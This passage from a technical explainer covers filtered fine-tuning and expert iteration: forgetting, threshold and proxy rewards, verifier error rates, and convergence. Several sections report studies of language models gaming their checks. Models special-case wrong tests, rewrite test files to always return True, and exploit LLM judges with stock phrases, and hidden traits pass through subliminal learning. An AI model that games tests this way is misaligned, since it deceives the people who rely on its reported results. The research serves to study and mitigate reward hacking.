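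They then separated two possible reasons why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. It penalizes wrong answers, and it trains on-policy, meaning on fresh answers from the current version of the model. One of their variants sampled fresh answers at every step but trained only on the correct ones, which is filtered fine-tuning with constant resampling. On the science questions, it caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning, so the fresh sampling seems to be the reason.

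Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by distance from the starting model. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In their language models it accounted for 71%. They also prove that P₊, the distribution of kept answers, is the closest to π₀ of all distributions that always succeed. This follows in one line from the definition of P₊. For any distribution q over successful answers to a prompt,

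KL(q ‖ P₀) = KL(q ‖ P₊) + ln(1/c),

which is smallest when q equals P₊.

The proof and the experiments measure distance in opposite directions, so the proof does not show that filtered fine-tuning is the safest choice. In the experiments, the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π̂), which is infinite if π̂ gives zero probability to anything π₀ does. The ideal target π₊ gives zero probability to every failure, so KL(π₀ ‖ π₊) is infinite if π₀ ever fails.

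In practice, sampling once from π₀ isn't enough to prevent forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters, either on correct answers each model had generated before training or on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. For similar gains on the target task, training on a model's own answers lowered scores on other tasks much more than reinforcement learning did. Training on the larger model's answers could lower them even further. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way gained 11.1 percentage points on general-knowledge questions but lost an average of 38.5 points on the other tasks, which included two tests of safety behavior. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing on the other tasks.

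A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but also the gains. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely solved the problem. Chen and colleagues also report that KL divergence from the starting model didn't always predict forgetting in their experiments, so distance is at best part of the explanation. The training target can be close to π₀ on the training prompts while the fitted model ends up far from π₀ on other prompts.

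### Habits inside correct answers

Filtering changes the frequency of any trait that correlates with passing the filter. Exact imitation multiplies each action's probability by Q/V, so a habit that doesn't affect success stays as common as before.

Suppose π₀ rounds intermediate results to whole numbers in 30% of its attempts. If every training problem has whole-number intermediate results, rounding doesn't affect the answers, so about 30% of the kept solutions include it. On new problems with decimal intermediate results, rounding makes the answer wrong. Even a perfect filter on the final answers to the training problems could not have removed this habit. Small samples can make it worse. If the developer keeps one solution per problem, about 30% of the problems have only a rounded solution in the training data, and the model can learn to associate rounding with whatever those problems happen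 to have in common.

### Training under a different prompt

Researchers trained a model only on honest answers, and it cheated more afterward because those answers carried habits the filter did not check. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each came with test cases, one of them wrong. The only way to pass the wrong test was to special-case it by writing code that returns the wrong result for that one input. They instructed the model in the system prompt to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and it did so in 28% of its answers.

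The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and selected honest ones. They screened these with a language model and checked them by hand, which caught two or three special cases that the language model had missed. The training set had only 146 answers. They then deleted the system prompt from the training examples and fine-tuned the model on them.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model special-cased significantly more often than before training. Its rate was nearly as high as that of a model trained only on special-cased answers, but critics noted that the second model's training examples still included the system prompt, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. In the most informative control, which used honest answers and kept the system prompt, the rate of special-casing fell.

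Critics also asked to see the reasoning that came before the code, suspecting that it was less honest than the code. In half of the 146 answers, the model mentioned the test cases. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that a test was wrong. In a random sample of ten, the researchers judged two clearly suspicious and one borderline. This helps explain the result, because the filter checked the code but training also taught the model to imitate the reasoning. The researchers had not trained a model on the code alone, which would show how much the reasoning contributed.

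As an invented example, suppose reasoning about the tests leads to special-casing half the time and other reasoning leads to it 5% of the time. Without the system prompt, 10% of the model's reasoning is about the tests, so it special-cases 9.5% of the time. With the prompt, half of the reasoning is about the tests and the rate is 27.5%. After the developer removes the special-cased answers, 34% of the remaining ones still reason about the tests. If training teaches the model to reason that way 34% of the time but doesn't change what each kind of reasoning leads to, the rate becomes 20.5%. Training on this data therefore reduces special-casing from 27.5% if the prompt stays, but increases it from 9.5% if the prompt is removed.

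Results in other models are consistent with this. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers, with the system prompt removed from the examples, raised the cheating rate in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with. In every model, the rate ended up higher than when the prompt was kept.

An exact fit would have removed the cheating, because every answer in the file was honest. Deleting the prompt invalidates the floor c · exp(δ), which requires that the successes come from the policy used to measure c and P₀. In the invented example, a developer who measures both without the system prompt gets a floor of 1.13, an impossible success rate. Measuring them with the prompt that generated the data gives a correct floor of 0.76, just below the true honest-answer rate of 0.795. But the model's honest-answer rate without the prompt was 0.905 before training,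 so a floor of 0.76 can't rule out the decline.

The researchers tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they doubt that the effect explains cheating by today's leading models. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses the change of prompt to reduce misbehavior. The model generates answers under instructions that discourage misbehavior and is then trained on them as though the instructions had permitted it. This reduced flattery, code that special-cases incorrect tests, and two other ways of gaming a flawed training signal, without any improvement to the signal.

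### Subliminal learning

A reader could see the suspicious reasoning in the coding experiment, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, there is nothing visible to remove. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a setup in which a developer tells a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and has it continue sequences of numbers. Although the data contains no mention of cats, a student model trained only on the numbers sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal.

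The effect is reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models when developers fine-tune them through OpenAI's service, and researchers have also found it in smaller open Qwen and Gemma models. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. If that is right, the effect may be much weaker when developers train all the parameters.

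It also seems to depend on the teacher and student being the same model underneath, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from the same parameters and the teacher then moves by a small amount Δ, which gives it the trait. On a number sequence, its outputs differ from the student's by about GΔ, where the matrix G describes how the outputs respond to the parameters. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by η · GᵀGΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap of that step with Δ is

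Δ · (η GᵀGΔ) = η · |GΔ|²,

which is never negative, whatever the training prompts are about. The step therefore moves the student toward the teacher, or at right angles to that direction, but never away. Between two different models the parameters don't correspond and the argument fails. It is only approximate for a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt.

Filtered fine-tuning often meets the condition of a shared starting point, because developers commonly train a model on its own successes. If the model generated those successes under the same prompt used in training, Δ is zero and there is no hidden trait to pass on. The risk arises when the generator is a copy of the model modified by a special prompt or earlier fine-tuning.

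## When the filter differs from the reward that matters

The guarantees for exact imitation apply to passing the filter, and they extend to reward only if trajectories pass the filter exactly when they earn the reward. That condition fails when a developer turns a graded reward into pass or fail, and when the filter accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones.

### Thresholds that lower the average

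Suppose a slot machine has a safe arm that always pays 0.1 and a risky arm that pays +1 or −1 equally often. The starting policy pulls each arm half the time and averages 0.05. If the developer keeps only attempts that paid more than 0.1, every kept attempt is a win on the risky arm. A policy that fits these attempts exactly always pulls the risky arm and averages 0, which is worse than the starting policy even though every training example earned the highest possible reward.

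Even a threshold of zero can lower the average reward, as ml-notes shows with another machine. One arm always pays 1, and a jackpot arm pays 100 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. Pulling them equally often averages 5.5 per pull. Out of 1,000 such pulls, the developer keeps those that pay more than zero, which are all 500 on the steady arm but only about 50 on the jackpot arm. The policy trained on these pulls chooses the steady arm ten times in eleven and averages 1.8.

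The variance proof for pass/fail rewards still holds in both examples, but only for the pass rate. The pass rate rises from 25% to 50% on the first machine and from 55% to 92% on the second, while the average reward falls on both.

Both examples depend on luck. If the same actions always earn the same reward, claim (c) also holds for a threshold. A developer who grades written answers with a fixed scoring program can therefore use a threshold safely, provided that the score measures what matters. A threshold is not guaranteed to be safe for an agent whose score depends partly on chance.

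The possible loss of reward is limited when the reward is a success bonus that shrinks with each step the agent takes. Some developers do this by multiplying the bonus by a factor γ, slightly below 1, at every step. If no attempt lasts more than T steps and the filter keeps every success, the trained policy's average reward is at least γ^T times the starting policy's. With γ = 0.99 and at most 50 steps, the trained policy keeps at least 61% of the starting policy's average reward.

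### Keeping trajectories in proportion to their reward

Russo fixes this without a threshold. The developer rescales rewards to between 0 and 1 and keeps each trajectory with probability equal to its rescaled reward. For example, a trajectory with a rescaled reward of 0.7 has a 70% chance of entering the training file. The overall probability of keeping a trajectory then equals the expected rescaled reward, so raising one raises the other, and claim (c) holds again.

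| | Starting policy | Threshold | Kept in proportion to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and risky arms | 0.05 | 0 | 0.052 |
| Steady and jackpot arms | 5.5 | 1.8 | 9.2 |

The gain from one decision equals the variance of the actions' average rewards divided by the gap between the starting policy's average reward and the reward that the developer maps to zero. This gap is smallest when the developer maps the lowest possible reward to zero. But on the first machine the lowest possible reward is −1, far below the starting policy's average of 0.05, so the policy hardly improves.

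The repair discards a lot of data, keeping only 5.5% of attempts on the jackpot machine. Weighting each trajectory's loss by its rescaled reward has the same target but discards only trajectories whose rescaled reward is zero. Peters and Schaal took this approach with robot arms.

### When a proxy helps and when it harms

A threshold is an example of a proxy reward, meaning a success criterion that stands in for the true one. It can do better than proportional sampling, and Russo's Proposition 7.1 gives the exact condition for a single decision:

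gain with the proxy / gain with proportional sampling = √(proxy influence / true influence) × alignment.

Both gains are in true reward. Influence is the action-influence defined earlier, the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. The proxy's influence uses pass rates, and the true influence uses expected rescaled rewards. Alignment is the correlation between pass rates and expected rescaled rewards across the actions π₀ takes.

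With two arms that differ on both measures, alignment can only be 1 or −1. It is −1 on both machines because the arm that passes more often has the lower average reward. On the jackpot machine the two influences happen to be equal, so the ratio is −1, and the threshold loses the same 3.7 that proportional sampling gains. On the other machine the threshold's influence is 441 times the true influence. The square root of 441 is 21, so the threshold loses 21 times as much as proportional sampling gains.

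The policy improvement theorem extends one direction of the result to longer tasks. If alignment is zero or positive in every situation, fitting exactly to the proxy cannot lower the expected reward.

Russo illustrates the tradeoff with a simulation of 100 arms. One special arm reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards cluster near 0 and near 1, so they often exceed the special arm's. The starting policy chooses among the arms at random. A moderately high threshold improves on proportional sampling because the special arm nearly always passes and the others mostly fail. At a very high threshold, the other arms pass more often than the special one, and performance falls below the starting policy's.

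This example assumes that all 99 volatile arms have the same distribution, taken from the middle of Russo's range. Proportional sampling raises the special arm's probability from 1% to 1.8%. A threshold of 0.8 raises it to 3.0% instead, since the special arm passes 92% of the time and the others 30%. At a threshold of 0.99, the special arm passes 1.5% of the time and the others 6.4%, so the special arm's probability drops to 0.24%. A developer who looks only at the training file would see its quality improve with each increase in the threshold, because the remaining examples always have higher scores.

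### When a high target recovers a good policy

A related method keeps every trajectory and gives the model its total reward as an extra input. In use, the developer asks for a high total. With unlimited data and an exact fit, asking for success gives the same policy as filtering for success. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that such a policy earns close to what the developer asks for under three conditions:

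- From every starting situation, the starting policy earns the requested total with probability at least α.
- At each step, the environment departs from its usual response with probability at most ε.
- The request falls by whatever reward the agent has already collected.

If a task has H steps, each worth between 0 and 1, the shortfall is then at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the policy falls short of the requested reward by at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If the request is so high that only 1% of trajectories earn it, the limit rises to 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum reward. A higher request can lead to a higher reward, but luck plays a larger part in the trajectories that meet it.

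If the environment is deterministic, ε is zero and the policy earns exactly the reward the developer requests. Requesting the best possible total then produces an optimal policy, provided that total occurs in the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that even slight randomness can remove this guarantee. In one of their examples, a good action succeeds 99% of the time, but the starting policy takes it only 1% of the time. The rest of the time, the policy takes a bad action that succeeds 1% of the time. Each action produces half of the successes, so the trained policy chooses them equally often and succeeds 50% of the time. Claim (c) holds, since this is 25 times the starting policy's success rate of about 2%. But it is only slightly more than half the good action's success rate.

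Rare successes are a problem even in a deterministic environment. In one example with H steps, one route earns up to 1 point per step and the other 0.5, but the starting policy seldom takes the action that earns points on the better route. Only the better route can produce a total above H/2, and the starting policy reaches such a total with probability at most 10^(−H/2). For a 20-step task, that is at most one attempt in 10 billion. Most trajectories with lower positive totals come from the worse route, so requesting one of those totals favors that route.

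Filtering has the same weakness because it judges whole trajectories. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove nearly the same limits for imitating only the top-scoring fraction of the data. Methods that imitate whole trajectories generally cannot combine the good first half of one with the good second half of another, but dynamic programming can, because it estimates the value of each situation and builds a plan from individual steps.

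Their experiments support this, though on small simulated tasks. The goal was to move a point to the center of a plane, and the training data came from a random walk that drifted elsewhere. When a ring of penalties surrounded the center, few or none of the recorded attempts had a positive total reward, and models conditioned on high totals never achieved one. These models did well when the reward rose smoothly toward the center. On larger robotics datasets, dynamic programming usually did better than reward-conditioned models, most clearly in mazes where success required combining parts of different attempts. The latter were competitive when trained on human demonstrations that were already good.

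### Taking the luck out of the score

Paster and colleagues address luck with a method called ESPER, which sorts trajectories into clusters and replaces each trajectory's reward with its cluster's average. When forming the clusters, ESPER penalizes any grouping that helps a second network predict the environment's random responses. It then trains a policy to act according to the average reward the developer requests.

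In the earlier example of two servers, one cluster would hold all the attempts on server A and another all the attempts on server B. Every attempt on A would have a score of 0.8, whether or not it succeeded, and every attempt on B a score of 0.2. A developer who asks for a score of 0.8 gets a policy that always picks A, whereas filtering for success does not produce such a policy.

Paster and colleagues tested this on the gambling task described earlier, on the puzzle game 2048, and on Connect Four against an opponent that ignores the rightmost column with probability 20%. Much of the Connect Four data came from a player that always used that column, a strategy that wins only if the opponent doesn't block it. The best achievable average is 1 on each task.

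| Task | Asking for a high reward | ESPER | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Conservative Q-learning is a dynamic programming method. ESPER must first learn a reasonable model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that its training can be sensitive to the settings.

Another approach filters individual actions by estimated advantage, which is how much better an action is on average than the policy's usual choice. This removes the luck of a single outcome but introduces estimation error. Grigsby and Qi (2021) tried it in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, using simulated control tasks with up to 65 poor examples for every expert one. Most of the estimates were close to zero, so many examples passed or failed the filter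 because of random error in the estimator.

### What wrong verdicts do to the training file

A filter can also be wrong about whether an attempt succeeded. A false positive is a wrong answer that passes, and a false negative is a right answer that fails. Let f be the fraction of wrong answers that pass and m the fraction of right answers that fail. For a prompt that π₀ answers correctly with probability c, the share of kept answers that are correct is

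c(1 − m) / [ c(1 − m) + (1 − c)f ].

Suppose f is 5% and m is zero. If π₀ succeeds on 10% of its attempts, 1,000 attempts produce on average 100 right answers, which all pass, and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 pass. Of the 145 kept answers, 69% are correct. If π₀ succeeds on 1% of its attempts, 10 right answers and 49.5 wrong ones pass on average, so only 17% of the kept answers are correct. With the same checker, the kept answers can therefore be mostly correct on one problem and mostly wrong on another, depending on how often π₀ succeeds.

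In text generation with an exact fit, this share is also the trained policy's true success rate. It is at least c whenever 1 − m is at least f, so claim (c) holds for any checker that is at least as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. The support restriction fails for any f above zero. The floor c · exp(δ) still holds for the pass rate, but to get a floor on true success, a developer has to subtract the rate at which the trained policy produces wrong answers that pass.

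False positives do the most damage on prompts that π₀ cannot solve, because every answer those prompts add to the training file is wrong. Sampling more answers per prompt makes this worse. Hou and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers per prompt and kept one that passed. With that procedure, a filter with a 5% false-positive rate and independent errors would accept a wrong answer for 99.9% of the prompts π₀ cannot solve.

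False negatives are usually less harmful than false positives. If a checker rejects 10% of right answers at random and never accepts a wrong one, the developer loses a tenth of the correct examples, but the target distribution stays the same.

### Random and systematic errors

The effect of further training depends on whether the checker's errors are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. An error is systematic if it depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as a particular word.

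Random errors wash out over further rounds. The formula for the share of correct answers is simpler in terms of odds, the number of right answers per wrong one:

odds after filtering = odds before × (1 − m) / f.

With f = 5% and m = 0, exact fitting multiplies the odds of success by 20 in each round. A success rate of 1% rises to 17% after one round, 80% after two, and 99% after three.

Now suppose the checker passes any answer to 17 × 24 that contains "408", and that 5% of π₀'s wrong answers are "1408". As before, if π₀ starts at 10% correct, one round raises this to 69%. All the remaining answers pass the checker, including the wrong ones, so further rounds change nothing. The model scores 100% on the developer's checker but answers "1408" nearly a third of the time.

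Adding more checkers has a similar limit. Two independent checkers with 5% false-positive rates would raise the share of correct answers from 1% to 80% in a single round, but checkers that make the same mistakes do no better than one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which the errors of nine leading language-model judges overlapped so much that the nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

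Experiments on noisy checkers mostly use reinforcement learning, but they show a similar division. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes random errors and finds that learning succeeds if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the same condition as for exact filtered fine-tuning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model trained on programming problems reached a peak score of 0.892 when the false positive and false negative rates were both 5%, and 0.869 when both were 30%. Those runs used a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

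Egashira and colleagues added systematic errors to a checker for sums of long decimals. In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word, and its reasoning remained mostly sound. Its true success rate stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented output, and its true success rate fell to 0.6%. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it made fewer errors at the start.

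Exact filtered fine-tuning could stall in the same way but could not collapse like this. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of answers that score below the average for their prompt, whereas filtering preserves the ratio between the probabilities of right and wrong answers that pass the filter.

### How often real verifiers are wrong

Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, but the programs accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct.

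Many of these errors come from formatting. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) measures them without human judges by rewriting the reference answer in an equivalent form, such as 0.5 for 1/2, so any checker that rejects the rewritten answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. They also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

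Language models that act as judges tend to err in the other direction. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. If those rates were the same on every problem, the kept answers would be correct in these proportions:

| Filter | π₀ right 50% of the time | π₀ right 10% of the time | π₀ right 1% of the time |
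|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false positives, no false negatives | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| Rule-based checker | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Language-model judge | 71% | 22% | 2% |

The judges' errors are also often systematic. Some judges approve an answer that consists of a single colon or a stock opening phrase. In one training run, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Error rates measured before training can become outdated. As the model producing the answers got stronger, one judge without an answer key went from accepting 32% of wrong answers to 83%.

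A wrong program can pass its tests if they don't exercise the faulty behavior. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that searched for patches known to be incorrect that still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Ordinary attempts would presumably exploit the tests less often, since they don't search for such patches deliberately.

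Checkers written by a language model can reject every attempt at a task, including the correct ones. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which evaluates model-written checkers for agent tasks, between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from checkers that did this. Filtering fine-tuning data with such a checker removes the whole task from the training file. An average false-negative rate doesn't reveal this, because the same rate could come from losing a few examples of every task.

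### One percent contamination

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tracks the effects of a flawed filter through fine-tuning and into reinforcement learning. The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives a file for its solution and a file with the test. It can edit both, so it can pass either by solving the problem or by rewriting the test to always return "True". A separate check of the arithmetic, never used in training, shows whether the model solved the problem.

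Of about 16,000 attempts collected from OpenAI's o4-mini, the 15,599 that passed the test were kept. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find a solution. About 1.2% of the kept attempts were cheats, a smaller share than in most of the files in the table above.

After fine-tuning on this file, the models cheated at a rate close to zero, as the arithmetic for an exact fit would predict. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B came to cheat in 80% to 90% of attempts and got worse at solving the problems honestly. Neither model learned to cheat when given the same reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after both stages of training.

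Fine-tuning also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always overrode the test, whereas a smaller model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number. The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before training to 38% after both stages.

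Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the proportion of cheats matters by training three smaller models on files of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Higher proportions led to earlier cheating in all three models. In Qwen2.5-3B, cheating leveled off at about 19% of attempts with the 5% file and roughly half with the 10% and 20% files.

An evaluation right after fine-tuning would not have revealed the problem, but checking a random sample of the training file probably would have. If 1.2% of the examples are cheats, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 100 has a 70% chance.

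*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tried a remedy during reinforcement learning. It added a reward for answers that a second network could not tell apart from demonstrations, 10% of which were cheats. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back to almost zero, probably because it had become far more common in the model's answers than in the demonstrations, which made those answers easy for the second network to identify.

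Of the remedies Khalifa and colleagues tried, a better filter produced the highest true success rate, about 78%. They used the arithmetic check to remove every cheat from the file before fine-tuning, then ran the same reinforcement learning with the same flawed test. Cheating stayed near zero throughout.

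## Repeating the procedure: convergence in theory and losses from sampling

After training a model on its own successes, a developer can sample from the new model, filter again and fine-tune again. Researchers call this expert iteration. We assume for now that every round fits its target exactly and that the filter is accurate, since repetition doesn't correct systematic filter errors.

### What k exact rounds do

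One exact round multiplies each action's probability by Q(a)/V. For a single decision, Q(a) is the same in every round, so after k rounds

π_k(a) = π₀(a) · Q(a)^k / Σ π₀(b) · Q(b)^k.

In the two-server example, each round multiplies the odds of choosing server A by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The probability of choosing A rises from 50% to 80%, then 94%, then 98%. The success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.68, then 0.76, then 0.79, approaching the 0.80 achieved by always choosing A.

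Convergence takes far longer for the two arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Each round multiplies the odds of the better arm by only 0.505/0.495, or 1.0202. The odds must reach 99 to 1 to put 99% of the probability on the better arm, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.0202, or about 230 rounds.

If a whole written answer counts as one action and the answer key is fixed, Q is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power doesn't change it. After one exact round, further rounds add nothing. Repetition helps with written answers only because real rounds are inexact.

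When a task has several decisions, Q changes from round to round because later decisions improve. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes, and π₀ takes each equally often. Route A succeeds half the time. Route B succeeds if the agent then enters the right code, which π₀ does 20% of the time.

| Exact rounds completed | Probability of route B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
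| 2 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

After one round, the agent always enters the right code, so route B always succeeds. But that round also makes route B less common, because π₀ often entered the wrong code there. Later rounds make route B more common again.

The success rate rises throughout, even while the better route is losing probability. Exact imitation of successes can't lower the success rate in any situation, and the same proof applies in each round with the latest policy in place of π₀. Each round's success rate is therefore a floor for all later rounds. If the developer measures a success rate of 0.72 after the second round, it can't fall below 0.72 in any later round.

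### Convergence to the best policy

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that repeating the procedure makes the success rate converge to the best possible one under three main conditions: the fit is exact, every reward is positive, and the starting policy gives every action some probability. The paper studies the method that Peters and Schaal used on robot arms. The exact update in that method is the formula for π₊ with expected total reward in place of the success rate. With finitely many situations and actions, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks at least geometrically. For the two nearly equal bandit arms, it eventually shrinks by about 2% per round.

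Pass/fail tasks violate the condition on rewards because a failure earns zero. Adding 1 to every reward would satisfy it, but failures would then stay in the training data with half the weight of successes. With that change, the two arms would need about 690 rounds instead of 230 to reach 99%. Štrupl and colleagues discuss zero rewards but don't give a full proof for that case.

They also correct Peters and Schaal's earlier claim that certain increasing transformations of the reward leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.67. Replacing each reward r with 3^r changes the averages to 3 and 3.67, so repeated training converges on the worse arm.

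### How often to sample again

A developer doesn't have to finish fitting one batch before collecting the next. At the other extreme, the developer takes a single gradient step and then samples again. That procedure is REINFORCE, as Russo shows. While the model being trained still equals π₀, the gradient of the average log-probability of successes is

E over P₊ of [ ∇ log P̂(τ) ] = (1/c) · E over π₀ of [ R(τ) · ∇ log P̂(τ) ] = (1/c) · ∇J.

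The first equality holds because filtering weights each trajectory by R(τ)/c. The second holds because P̂ · ∇ log P̂ equals ∇P̂, so the average is the gradient of the success rate J = Σ P̂(τ) · R(τ). The only difference from REINFORCE is the factor 1/c, which the learning rate can absorb. From the second step on the same batch, the gradient points toward a better fit to π₊ and no longer in the direction that raises J fastest.

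Balancing the prompts so that each contributes the same number of successes changes what the procedure maximizes. Balancing divides each prompt's gradient by that prompt's success rate, so the procedure raises the average logarithm of the success rates, which gives more weight to hard prompts.

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes everything between these extremes, using an algorithm that draws new samples after every S gradient steps. The analysis assumes a single decision with one best action, positive average rewards, and a softmax policy with a separate score for each action. It also assumes infinitely many samples, so every gradient is exact. If the learning rate is not too large, the policy converges to the best action for any fixed S. After T gradient steps, the shortfall is eventually proportional to 1/T, so halving it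 takes about twice as many steps. S affects only how long it takes to reach this phase.

The 1/T rate is consistent with the geometric rate because the first is measured in gradient steps and the second in exact rounds. As a softmax policy nears certainty, its gradients shrink, so fitting each new target closely takes more and more steps.

Sampling less often can be much faster if the best action starts out rare. Suppose three actions have average rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, and π₀ takes them with probabilities 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50. A REINFORCE step changes each action's score in proportion to how often the policy takes it, so the second-best action's score rises about 19 times as fast as the best one's. The policy can then settle on the second-best action for a long time. An exact round instead multiplies each action's probability by its reward divided by the average reward, so the best action's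 probability grows by the largest factor, from 1% to 2%.

Let x be the starting probability of the best action and A the number of actions. Wang and colleagues prove that sampling after every step takes at least on the order of (1/x)^(A−1) steps to get close to the best reward. Sampling every S steps, with S on the order of 1/x, takes at most on the order of (1/x) · ln(1/x) steps. For x = 0.01 and ten actions, these bounds are 10^18 and 460 steps, ignoring constants. In their simulations, sampling after every step kept the policy at the second-best action's reward for a long period, while sampling every 512 steps brought it close to the best reward.

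That advantage depends on having infinite samples. In the simulation with 100 actions, the best action started with a probability of one in 1,000. A developer with a finite number of samples would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### How rare actions disappear

An action with probability 0.01 is absent from 100 samples 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.37. If the action succeeds half the time, the chance that the training file contains none of its successes is 61%. If other actions did succeed in the same situation, an exact fit to the file gives the missing action zero probability, so no later round can sample it.

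A softmax never gives an action zero probability, but it can make the probability so small that the action is unlikely to be sampled again. If fitting lowers the action's probability to one in a million, a later round of 100 samples has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it.

Sampling can permanently eliminate even the action that exact rounds would eventually favor. Suppose π₀ takes route B only 5% of the time and enters the right code on a fifth of those attempts, so 1% of all attempts succeed by route B. Exact rounds would eventually make route B almost certain. But with 100 attempts in the first round, there is a 37% chance that the file contains no success by route B, in which case the agent settles on route A, with a success rate of 0.5.

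Random variation also matters for common actions if their success rates are close. With the two nearly equal arms, one exact round moves the better arm's share from 50% to 50.5%. If the developer keeps 100 successes per round, chance alone typically moves the share by 5 percentage points. Repeated rounds eventually leave only one arm. By a standard approximation from population genetics, where the same mathematics describes competing gene variants, the probability that the worse arm remains is about 12%. With ten successes per round the probability is 45%, and with 1,000 it is negligible.

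If two actions are equally good, chance alone decides which one survives. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives the average loss as 1/N of the remaining diversity per generation, when each generation trains only on N samples from the last. For the prompt 17 × 24, with 40 correct answers kept per round and the two methods starting in a three-to-one ratio, the chance that two random answers use different methods halves in about 27 rounds. Eventually only one method remains, and a quarter of the time it is the one that started out less common. The success rate on this prompt never changes, so the developer would not notice the loss by measuring it, but the loss would matter on a prompt where only the lost method works.

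If a policy never samples good behavior, the filter has none to keep, whether the model never learned the behavior, lost it in earlier rounds, or is avoiding it. Russo notes that the method does not force exploration, so progress can stall once the policy stops trying alternatives, and suggests adding exploration when collecting data. Adding exploration changes the guarantee. If the developer replaces a tenth of the agent's choices with random ones, exact fitting guarantees a result no worse than the agent with those random choices. That agent may be worse than the original.

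### How errors add up

Even if nothing disappears, small fitting errors can accumulate. The floor from the likelihood gain applies to each round in turn, so after k rounds

J ≥ c · exp(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_k),

where the developer measures each δ on fresh successes from the policy that generated that round's data. If overfitting makes every δ equal to −0.01, 50 rounds reduce the floor to 61% of the starting success rate.

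Written answers to a single prompt are an exception, because the filter removes all earlier mistakes before the next round. If the latest model's KL divergence from its target is 0.02, its guaranteed minimum reward is 0.98, however badly earlier rounds went. Only the loss of variety carries over from those rounds.

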